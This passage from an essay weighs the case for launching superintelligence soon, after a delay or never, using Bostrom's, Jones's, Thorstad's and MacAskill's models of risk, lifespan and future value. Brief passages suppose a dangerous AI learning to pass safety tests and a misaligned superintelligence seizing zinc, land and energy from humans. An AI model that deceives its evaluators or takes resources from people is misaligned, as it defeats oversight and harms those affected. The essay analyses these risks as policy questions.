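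People also disagree about whether to discount future years of life at all. A 30-year-old may care little about being alive at 90 and feel differently at 89, which suggests that discounting reflects impatience more than a person's real interests. But it is less clear that someone today has a strong interest in the life of a future self 1,000 years from now who shares few of their memories or concerns.

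### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose that research removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at x0, then after t years it is x0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). A person's expected remaining life is the time they expect to live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that they survive until the launch and that it succeeds:

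E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − x0 e^(−rt))/m1

The delay that makes this as large as possible is

t = (1/r) × ln[x0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research cuts it by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the part in brackets is 2.68, so the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 19 percent, and about 21 percent of the people in the model have died of other causes. With this delay, people in the model can expect at the start to live about 910 more years on average, compared with 700 if they launch immediately and 40 if they never launch. The table shows how the result changes with the pace of research.

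| Risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Deaths from other causes first | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent | None | 700 years |
| 5 percent | 8.8 years | 32 percent | 20 percent | 774 years |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent | 21 percent | 910 years |
| 20 percent | 7.3 years | 10 percent | 17 percent | 1,059 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent | 9 percent | 1,231 years |

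In this model, people should launch when the risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), whatever the starting risk. A government that recalculated every year would therefore not keep postponing the launch. One year into a nine-year wait, it would find that eight years remained, as long as death rates and the pace of research stayed the same.

The model's death rate is too high for short delays. It is set at 2.5 percent a year, but the real figure is below 1 percent (62 million out of about eight billion), though it would rise as the people now alive grew older. At 1 percent, the best delay in the main example is 17 years, and the risk at launch is 8 percent.

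Discounting usually lengthens the best delay, because the risk of dying in the launch is near, while the centuries after a successful launch count for less. At a 3 percent rate, the best delay in the main example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. At the same rate, the delay would fall to 6.7 years if life after the launch were twice as good as life now. Even an infinitely good future would only reduce it to 3.6 years, because people would also have more reason to make sure they reached it. When the difference in quality is large, discounting shortens the delay, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. If life after the launch were ten times better, a 3 percent rate would cut the best delay from 9.1 to 4.1 years.

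Discounting has a much larger effect on the size of the loss. Without discounting, people alive now lose an average of about 870 years each if no one ever launches superintelligence, compared with launching it at the best time. At a discount rate of 3 percent, they lose the equivalent of five present years, or about two and a half if tool medicine gives them 100 years anyway.

### A pause at the end

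Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once an AGI exists but is not yet widely deployed, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause at this stage lasts months or a few years for a wide range of starting risks. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since in some cases people should even hurry towards AGI to begin the most productive research sooner.

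A tool-only settlement would forbid the AGI that researchers need for this work, so it could give up the fastest safety progress as well as the benefits of superintelligence. But the rates and durations are assumptions, and the plan works only if researchers have time to test a finished AGI and can contain it while they do. A company might have little chance to pause for those tests if its rivals were only a few months behind, as Bostrom thinks they are now.

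He also models the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its risk at that moment. At the starting values, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 percent, and one failure would raise it to about 80. The best policy in the model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result, and the model leaves out the possibility of a dangerous system learning to pass.

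### When never launching is best

If research cannot reduce the risk at all, people should never launch a system whose risk is above the now-or-never limit of 97 percent. With any steady progress, the formula gives a launch date, but that date may come too late to help many people. If the risk starts at 99 percent and research removes a thousandth of it each year, the best delay is 58 years. By then, about 77 percent of the people alive at the start have died, and the risk is still 93 percent.

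Very good tools could also make never launching the best choice. If medicine developed with these tools gave everyone 1,400 years of equally good life, superintelligence would offer living people nothing worth a risk of extinction. Bostrom points out that even if people stopped dying, launching could still eventually be worthwhile, provided it made life much better, people were somewhat impatient and safety kept improving.

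Living people would lose little from a permanent ban if a safe superintelligence is more than a century away. Even without a ban, almost none of them would live to see it unless other tools first made lives much longer. The loss would fall almost entirely on people not yet born, whom this view leaves out.

### Risk aversion about years of life

A person who would refuse a coin flip between double their remaining life and immediate death is risk-averse about years of life. Bostrom represents this by raising discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more caution. Studies in health economics suggest values of about 0.15 to 0.35, and he mainly uses 0.26. Someone with that value would want about a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining life before accepting that bet.

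At a 3 percent discount rate, this caution lowers the now-or-never limit from 44 to 35 percent. With γ at 0.35, the limit is 32 percent. The best delays also get longer, though Bostrom finds that the overall pattern holds. The formula cannot represent much stronger caution, because if γ were 1 or more, immediate death would have a value of minus infinity and no benefit would justify any risk of it.

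### Wealth or longer life?

Economists more often apply risk aversion to income, and usually assume it is much stronger there. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their average consumption of $40,000.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the risk. If γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a total risk of one in three. If γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent,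 they should not use the AI at all.

People stop much sooner when γ is 2 because extra money does little for them once they are well off. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 at average US consumption and only 7 at infinite consumption. Nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven risk of death to get from 6 to 7. Jones puts the limit at half that, about 7 percent, because incomes would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway.

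The benefit of living longer has no such ceiling, since people gain more years as well as better ones. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk and assumes AI halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
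|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 27 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited wealth. By Jones's formula, with γ at 2, infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 6 percent if tool AI could halve the death rate without superintelligence, compared with 30 percent if both gains required superintelligence. People alive now might therefore lose fairly little from a ban on superintelligence if they still had excellent medicine, even without the enormous wealth.

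Jones's totals include people born later, but the figures in the table would be the same for one person who discounted the future at 1 percent a year. When he removes nearly all discounting, the limit with a halved death rate rises above 90 percent, even with γ at 3. This is largely because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, so the result is mostly about future people.

His first models also leave out safety research. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends them, in part to address when to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing. The corrected results include cases, missing from the original, in which people should pause.

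*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a more basic problem with such models. They assume that a typical person's attitude to risk should also be humanity's attitude to its own extinction. People may reasonably want society to be more careful with everyone's lives than they are with their own money.

### Priority to the worst off

Old people have more reason than young people to want superintelligence soon. In the main timing example, without discounting, someone with eight years left to live should want a launch at once, even with a 50 percent risk. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years.

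A poor person also has less to lose than a rich one. By Jones's figures with γ at 2, a year of life is worth six times their annual consumption to the average American but 2.5 times to someone who consumes half as much. An AI that brought 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction would be worth the risk for the poorer person but not for the average American. Although poor countries have younger populations, Bostrom notes that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

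Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If those people are mainly the old, the sick and the poor, this is a reason to launch superintelligence sooner. But old people may not be worse off than young ones, because although they have fewer years left, they have already lived many more.

Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives, and thinks it is a mistake to judge by the years they have already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. He argues that the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it just because he has lived less so far. In rich countries, people now around 80 may do worst when judged by total lifespan, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have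 already lived longer than most people ever will.

Some people think a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. If so, the old would gain little from superintelligence, and the young could lose the normal lifespan they would probably get without it, so everyone should wait longer. Bostrom replies that later years seem less valuable now because they often bring illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remedy. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their next year in exchange for excellent health.

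Prioritarians still have a reason for caution if they consider how lives turn out as well as people's prospects beforehand. If a launch killed everyone, the worst-off people would be small children, who would have had far shorter lives than the old people the launch was meant to help.

### What failure would mean

All these limits apply to the risk of extinction, which may be lower than the risk of misalignment. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI indifferent to human welfare could have reasons not to destroy people. Suppose it wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If they can punish theft, the AI may do better to trade. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, it will take less so that they stay. Even an AI with no rivals has reason to leave people enough to keep producing, if it cares about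 its future supply. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that humans can neither punish nor escape, and that cares only about the short term.

The argument holds only if people produce something the AI cannot get more easily by itself. A superintelligence with robots could probably mine its own zinc, and it might then want the land and energy that people use. But if some misaligned systems would let people live long, good lives, then the acceptable risk of misalignment is higher than the acceptable risk of extinction. Bostrom suggests that the acceptable risk of misalignment could be as high as 100 percent under his simplest assumptions.

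Failure could also be worse than extinction. Bostrom's calculations leave out this possibility, although the medicine that could keep people alive for centuries could also be used to keep prisoners alive that long. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery as bad as a successful future would be good, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97 to 49 percent without discounting, and from 44 to 22 percent at a 3 percent discount rate.

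### Killing 97 people in 100

In a footnote, Bostrom says x can stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of a random 97 percent of people. Either way, each person has a 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, more than the 40 they have now. Most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for centuries. For anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, because the survivors of the random killing could have descendants.

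One reply is that the calculation shows only which choice gives the longest expected life, and people can reject that choice for other reasons. Another is that killing people picked by lottery differs morally from developing a risky technology, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. The lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, whereas a launch would kill or save everyone together.

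The first reply is sound, but it means that nobody can use the 97 percent figure alone to justify a launch. The second is weak when the risk is so high, because a person who launches a system expecting it to kill everyone can hardly claim to be just letting technology progress. The objection applies at lower risks too, since the model treats a 19 percent risk as equivalent to killing about one person in five. Jones acknowledges that his own model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the death of 10 percent of people, and that anyone who thinks extinction is worse may want a lower limit.

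### Longer lives without AGI

Critics also object that the paper barely examines the chance of much longer lives without AGI. Bostrom does model a sudden fall in death rates, to the level he expects from superintelligence, at the moment AGI becomes available. In that case, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically at a 3 percent discount rate. At 1.5 percent, they can become very long if the risk is still high. He never estimates how likely such a fall is, though he works through many assumptions about safety research.

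If there is a 10 percent chance that tools alone would give people 1,400 years, their average remaining life without superintelligence is 176 years instead of 40, and the now-or-never limit falls from 97 to 87 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the limit falls from 44 to 40 percent, and an even chance of reaching 100 years with tools would instead lower it to 34 percent. These rough estimates overstate the benefit of tools, because they assume that the treatments start working at once. The critics are right that leaving tools out makes haste look better than it should, but a modest chance of success with tools would not make a permanent ban best for people alive now.

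### Caring about descendants

People also want their families to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom considers affection between people alive now and expects its effects on timing to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but the grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. This leaves out any concern living people have for those not yet born.

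A person-affecting view can include concern for humanity's survival, because extinction would defeat something living people want. It is hard to tell how much they want it. Governments plan for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for centuries, but they also run up debts that later generations must pay. Falling birth rates are weak evidence of indifference, since people without children may still want humanity to survive.

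People who care even moderately about humanity's survival should wait much longer to launch superintelligence than purely self-interested people would. In the main timing example, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity safer could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to about 6 percent. They can wait this much longer because the last few years of waiting reduce each person's life expectancy fairly little.

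### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. If he is right, a government that launched on the basis of the model would override their wishes for their own supposed good. Most Americans in the Bryson Gillette poll saw ending disease, ageing and death as a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but the question did not measure what risk they would take.

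Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while leaving himself able to disown the conclusion by saying he was only exploring one perspective. The charge is partly fair. The paper states its limits clearly, but it also compares superintelligence to surgery for a fatal illness and ends with practical advice, and many readers will remember the comparison and the advice better than the limits.

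Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a system that might kill everyone. He is shocked that the paper does not discuss consent. Even he thinks it may be too much to require everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

A permanent ban also imposes a loss on people who never agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the gamble.

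## The loss judged by the whole future

A permanent ban would also bind everyone born after it, and they could vastly outnumber the people alive today. The longtermist view gives heavy weight to future generations, including people whose existence depends on what we do. In 2003, long before his calculations for people alive now, Bostrom tried to estimate how many future lives humanity loses by being slow to settle space.

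### Lives lost per second

Stars are giving off energy that nobody uses. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates how many people that energy could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it has about ten trillion (10^13) stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. If a simulated brain would have experiences like ours, each star could support 10^25 minds and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 every second.

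Bostrom repeats the estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost for each second of delay. Both estimates assume these lives would be worth living.

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should nearly always put safety before speed, even though the numbers seem to be a reason for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can probably speed up or slow down settlement only by years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, which is as much as ten million years of delay would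 lose.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* suggests an even slower loss of about one part in ten billion a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay would lose a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same ten years would lose a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much. Ord's estimate that one in five billion reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year implies a similar yearly rate of loss from delay.

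### A long delay compared with a permanent ban

The entry notes that writers also use "astronomical waste" for the loss when expansion fails altogether. That loss is far larger than the loss from delay. At Bostrom's rate, a thousand-year ban would lose a millionth of the future. If people never left the solar system, they would keep one star out of ten trillion.

Suppose a good superintelligence that filled the supercluster is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing. If a civilisation confined to the solar system is then worth a hundred-billionth (10^-11), launching a superintelligence has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success exceeds one in ten trillion. Even a reckless launch with a 1 percent chance of success would be far better than never launching. Waiting a million years to raise that chance from 1 to 2 percent would nearly double the expected value, so on this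 reckoning waiting for safety is the best of the three choices and never building is the worst.

But people with tools might leave the solar system. If their ships could maintain half the speed of light, they could reach an eighth of the volume that light can reach. The tool-only world might then be worth as much as 12.5, which raises the break-even chance to 12.5 percent. This assumes they would use each star as well as a superintelligence could. By Bostrom's two estimates, simulated people could outnumber biological people around the same stars by 10^15 to one, and a settlement that banned emulated minds would lose those simulated lives. Anyone who thinks a simulated person feels nothing can ignore that part of the loss.

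Waiting also loses more than the slow loss of galaxies suggests. If other dangers carry a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per century, each century of waiting loses as much expected value as ten million years of unused starlight, and a thousand years of waiting loses almost a tenth of the future's expected value. A longtermist should keep waiting only while research lowers the risk from AI faster than the risk from other dangers adds up.

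A 1 percent chance that a temporary ban never ends is an equally large loss, if people under the ban would never get far into space. How a ban ends therefore matters much more to a longtermist than whether it lasts 20 years or 200. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recommends reauthorisation clauses for major treaties, so that governments have to decide again whether to keep them. With such a clause in an AI treaty, a ban could last forever only if every later generation renewed it.

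### Is a comfortable tool-only world a catastrophe?

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four kinds. He defines all four in terms of technological maturity, which means having nearly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

- In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
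- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but uses it in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Permanent stagnation includes both collapses from which people never recover and plateaus, where progress levels off far below the maximum. A plateau counts even if nobody is unhappy. If tools gave everyone 150 healthy years and a high income, and progress then stopped for good, the result would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

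Whether a tool-only world would fit the definition depends on how far tools could take it. Human scientists who came close to technological maturity after 100,000 years would have been slow but would not have stagnated, though they would have if the remaining discoveries were too hard for them. A civilisation might also learn how to build a safe superintelligence and still refuse to build one. If that refusal gave up most of what people could achieve, flawed realisation may be the better description, because the civilisation would have the knowledge but not use it.

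The loss also has to be permanent. If each generation can repeal the ban, people still have their potential even though they aren't using it. But a world government that nobody could remove could take that choice away from everyone who came later.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* counts a change as an existential catastrophe if it keeps the future below 10 percent of the value it could otherwise have had. By that standard, anyone who thinks value rises in proportion to the number of good lives would have to count a happy, peaceful civilization confined to the solar system as a catastrophe.

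*Existential risk is badly named* argues that the word "existential" may mislead people by suggesting a threat to existence, and proposes discussing extinction and stagnation separately. Most ethical views give priority to preventing extinction, but how much priority to give preventing stagnation is a separate question. The distinction is useful here because calling a contented tool-only world a catastrophe only restates the belief that the missing future was worth a great deal, and gives someone who doubts that belief no new reason to accept it.

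### If the danger never falls

Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised Aschenbrenner's model of growth and safety, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks how much future there is likely to be. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the hazard rate per century. If r never changes, adding up the value of all the centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives

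value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

At a hazard of 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Oddly, the formula implies that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the risk was to begin with. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only v, the value of one extra century.

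Growth makes the future more valuable, but a high hazard still limits that value. If people spread out from Earth in every direction at a steady speed, the space they occupy grows with the cube of time, and value might grow with it. The table uses Thorstad's formulas to give the value of the future as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Hazard per century | No growth | Steady linear growth | Cubic growth |
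|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4 | 20 | 2,420 |
| 1 percent | 99 | 9,900 | 588 million |
| 0.1 percent | 999 | 999,000 | 6 trillion |

The cubic figures are for rapid expansion that begins at once, and they would be much lower if it started centuries from now. A civilisation facing a 20 percent hazard would probably die out before it settled many stars, so it would lose little by giving up the chance to settle galaxies.

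The formula can also compare a ban with a launch, assuming that a century is worth the same in either world and that a successful superintelligence would lower the hazard to 0.1 percent. If the tool-only world faces the 9 percent hazard implied by Ord's estimates without AI, its future is worth about 10 centuries, and a launch is better if it has more than a 1 percent chance of success. With the superforecasters' hazard of 0.6 percent, the tool-only future is worth 166 centuries, and the break-even chance is 17 percent. If superintelligence neither lowered the hazard nor made a century better, the two futures would be equally good, so no risk would be worth taking.

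Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes three common errors in calculating the value of preventing catastrophe. He argues that correcting them brings the value well below the leading estimates. Both papers are about the value of reducing risk, but a shorter or less certain future also reduces what people would lose by forgoing superintelligence.

### What could make the danger fall

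The future can still be enormously valuable if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent powerful technology, and that those that survive become much safer. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the future's astronomical value, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

In his example, the hazard is 20 percent per century during the time of perils and 0.1 percent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 present centuries if that time lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts one weekend, they should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy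 the time they have.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to fall:

- **Greater wisdom.** People might become more united and care about all of humanity instead of their own country. But a country with 5 percent of the world's population would then be protecting at most 20 times as many people, which falls far short of the motive for safety that the argument needs.
- **Settling space.** Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with its victims. Colonies around distant stars would have years of warning, but they are probably millennia away.
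- **Greater wealth.** Rich societies may spend too little on safety, because each country would rather let others pay. Safety technology can also be dangerous in itself. A machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could push them towards it.

In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. He says the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. If he is right about wisdom, space and wealth, superintelligence may look like the only way to make humanity safe.

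A tool-only world may not need a quick escape from danger. At a hazard of 1 percent per century, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries, which may be long enough to settle several stars and be protected by the distance between them. Better defences against disease or lasting treaties could also lower the hazard in the meantime. At 9 percent per century, its chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 12,000, so a world that dangerous would need help much sooner.

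The assumption of a constant hazard is doubtful. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the hazard stays at 20 percent per century and a 10 percent chance that it is only 0.001 percent. The future is then worth about 10,000 centuries on average, and almost all of that value comes from the case with the lower hazard.

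The reply makes a similar point about a less extreme disagreement. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, or 9.5 percent a century. Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, thinks this is at least ten times too high. If Ng's figure is a tenth of Stern's, or about 1 percent a century, and each is equally likely to be right, the average value of the future is about 54 centuries. A constant risk of 1.8 percent a century would give the same value, and that is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

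Thorstad's formula therefore makes the loss small only for someone who is almost sure that the danger will stay high forever. He has good reasons to doubt each story about how the danger will fall, but those doubts don't justify being almost sure that it never will.

### How good a surviving future would be

A civilisation can survive for a billion years and still waste most of its opportunities. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks humanity probably has more than an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but he expects the future that follows to be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one.

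If the chance of survival is exactly 80 percent and surviving futures average exactly 10 percent of the best possible value, removing all the risk to survival would add 2 percent of the best possible value (20 percent of 10 percent). Making every surviving future ideal would add 72 percent (80 percent of 90 percent), or 36 times as much. Raising the average from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

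MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think a great future is hard to reach because one moral mistake can spoil it. People could be rich and free but own billions of digital minds that can suffer. Or they could fill space with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter. In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. Each factor averages a half, so their product averages 1/32, or about 3 percent of the maximum. Because no factor can be negative, the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

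This lowers S, the value of a superintelligence that goes well. If "going well" means only that people survive and get what they ask for, the result may be worth 10 instead of 100. A tool-only world worth 20 would then be better. But T, the value of that world, must be measured on the same scale, and a world that seems excellent to the people in it may score very low.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in peace and great happiness, free to do almost anything that harms no one, on a restored Earth or beyond it. A tool-only settlement might achieve something like this. But if value rises in proportion to resources, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. The common-sense utopia would have far less, so the gross loss would still be nearly total.

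*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one must be barren or hollow. The people in the common-sense utopia would have wonderful lives, and most of the loss would be other good lives that never began.

MacAskill's argument strengthens the case for waiting. Governments that rush to launch a superintelligence may also rush decisions about who owns the stars and what rights digital minds have, and those decisions could last. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests international agreements to delay AGI so that people have more time to deliberate.

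A permanent ban could also make the future worse. The same paper describes a hypothetical strong world government that removes a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but reduces the value of civilisation by 5 percent at all future times. If a future with neither the risk nor the government is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without it. If enforcing a ban on superintelligence had the same side effect, the ban would have to prevent more than five percentage points of existential risk to do more good than harm.

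Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best path over time. If so, a free tool-only society might eventually recognise the cost of its ban and repeal it, and superintelligence would be long delayed rather than never built. *Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether such convergence is likely. People could learn what is good and not care, or a permanent ruler could avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind.

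### Views that shrink or reverse the loss

Most of the loss described so far depends on the total view in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On this view, every additional happy life makes the world better. Other views can lead to a different verdict on a permanent ban, as the table shows. In the table, a "risky launch" means building superintelligence soon, with a large chance of extinction, and a "long delay" means a long wait followed by a much safer launch.

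| View | Does never beat a risky launch? | Does never beat a long delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra happy life adds value | No, unless tools can reach most of the same future | No, with the same exception |
| Value has an upper limit | Yes, if tools can bring people close to it | Only if the safer launch still risks more than it would add |
| Creating happy people has no value | Depends on the risk and on how much living people would gain | About equal if the delay outlasts everyone now alive |
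| Only lives above a set quality add value | No if the new lives would be good enough; often yes if they would not | The same |
| Preventing suffering comes first | Usually, if people with tools stay near home | Yes, unless waiting makes widespread suffering very unlikely |
| Tiny chances should not decide | Only if the chance of success is tiny | No, if waiting makes success reasonably likely |

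#### An upper limit on value

Common sense supports some limit on how valuable a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks whether we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. Hardly anyone would say yes, but on the total view it can be right to accept even worse odds. If the limit is 100 and a tool-only utopia is worth 90, launching superintelligence is better than never launching only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. Launching after a delay that raised the chance to 95 percent would be slightly better than never launching.

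The main difficulty is deciding what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value again rises almost in proportion to what people add, so the limit hardly affects the choice. If the limit applies only to humanity's own contribution, it can support a permanent ban.

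Suffering makes the view stranger, because multiplying the torture in a world by ten seems to make it far worse, however bad it already was. If good has a limit and bad does not, a civilisation with access to 10^22 star systems can do far more harm than good. *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that a chance greater than one in 10^22 of filling them with misery would make human survival bad on average. The paper treats this result as an objection to the view. Anyone who accepted the view anyway would have a strong reason to keep civilisation small.

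#### No value in creating happy people

Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create additional happy people. If they are right, the empty galaxies are no loss. The choice between launching superintelligence and permanently banning it then depends largely on the interests of people alive now, including their risk of death and how they value very long lives. A launch delayed by several centuries would bring them nothing, so for them it would be about as good as no launch.

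A looser version of this view gives weight to how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not to how many there are. It favours a long delay over a permanent ban if superintelligence would greatly improve later lives and its eventual launch would be safe enough.

Many people who see no value in creating a happy life still think it wrong to create a miserable one. For them, a trillion new happy lives cannot make up for even a few miserable ones, so large-scale expansion can only make things worse. They should prefer a permanent ban on superintelligence to any launch that leads to such expansion, unless the launch would benefit existing people enough to outweigh the added misery.

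A critical-level view falls between this and the total view. It counts a new life as a gain only if its wellbeing exceeds a set level, and as a loss if its wellbeing falls below it. If the level is 50, ten billion people with wellbeing of 70 add 200 billion units, while a trillion people at 40 subtract ten trillion. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a future of happy but very short-lived digital beings could be worse than an empty one. On this view, a superintelligence that created fewer but longer and better lives would still be a great gain.

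#### Preventing suffering first

Suffering-focused ethics gives much more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness. If one miserable life counts as much as w happy ones, expansion does more good than harm only when the share of miserable lives is below 1/(1 + w). MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones, which puts the limit between 20 and 9 percent. At a weight of 1,000, the limit is 0.1 percent, and on the strictest views no amount of happiness can compensate for misery.

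On some of these views, settling other stars would be a moral catastrophe no matter how people divided them, and it would be best to leave most of the universe untouched. A misaligned superintelligence could also spread suffering, so building one might be worse than extinction. A long delay helps only if people use it to make such outcomes very unlikely.

Banning superintelligence would not be enough to prevent this, since people might still use tools to settle other stars and take farm animals along. Suffering on Earth would also continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and think their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. An aligned superintelligence might end factory farming much sooner. The suffering-focused case for a permanent ban therefore depends on whether people would stay near home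 and treat animals better without superintelligence.

#### Tiny chances of enormous value

Many people find the total view's break-even figure of one in ten trillion absurd. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to give up a certain good for a minute chance of something enormous. Someone who rejects fanaticism might treat any chance below, say, one in a million as zero. They would then prefer never building superintelligence to a launch that was almost certain to kill everyone.

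The refusal makes little difference at less extreme odds. One donor might lower the risk of extinction by only a trillionth, so the case for their donation may rest on a tiny chance of doing vast good. But humanity as a whole is choosing between futures whose chances may be 10 or 50 percent. Beckstead's point suggests that even surviving for a billion years is not a remote possibility. Someone can therefore reject the one-in-ten-trillion figure and still oppose a permanent ban, as long as careful work would give a reasonable chance of success.
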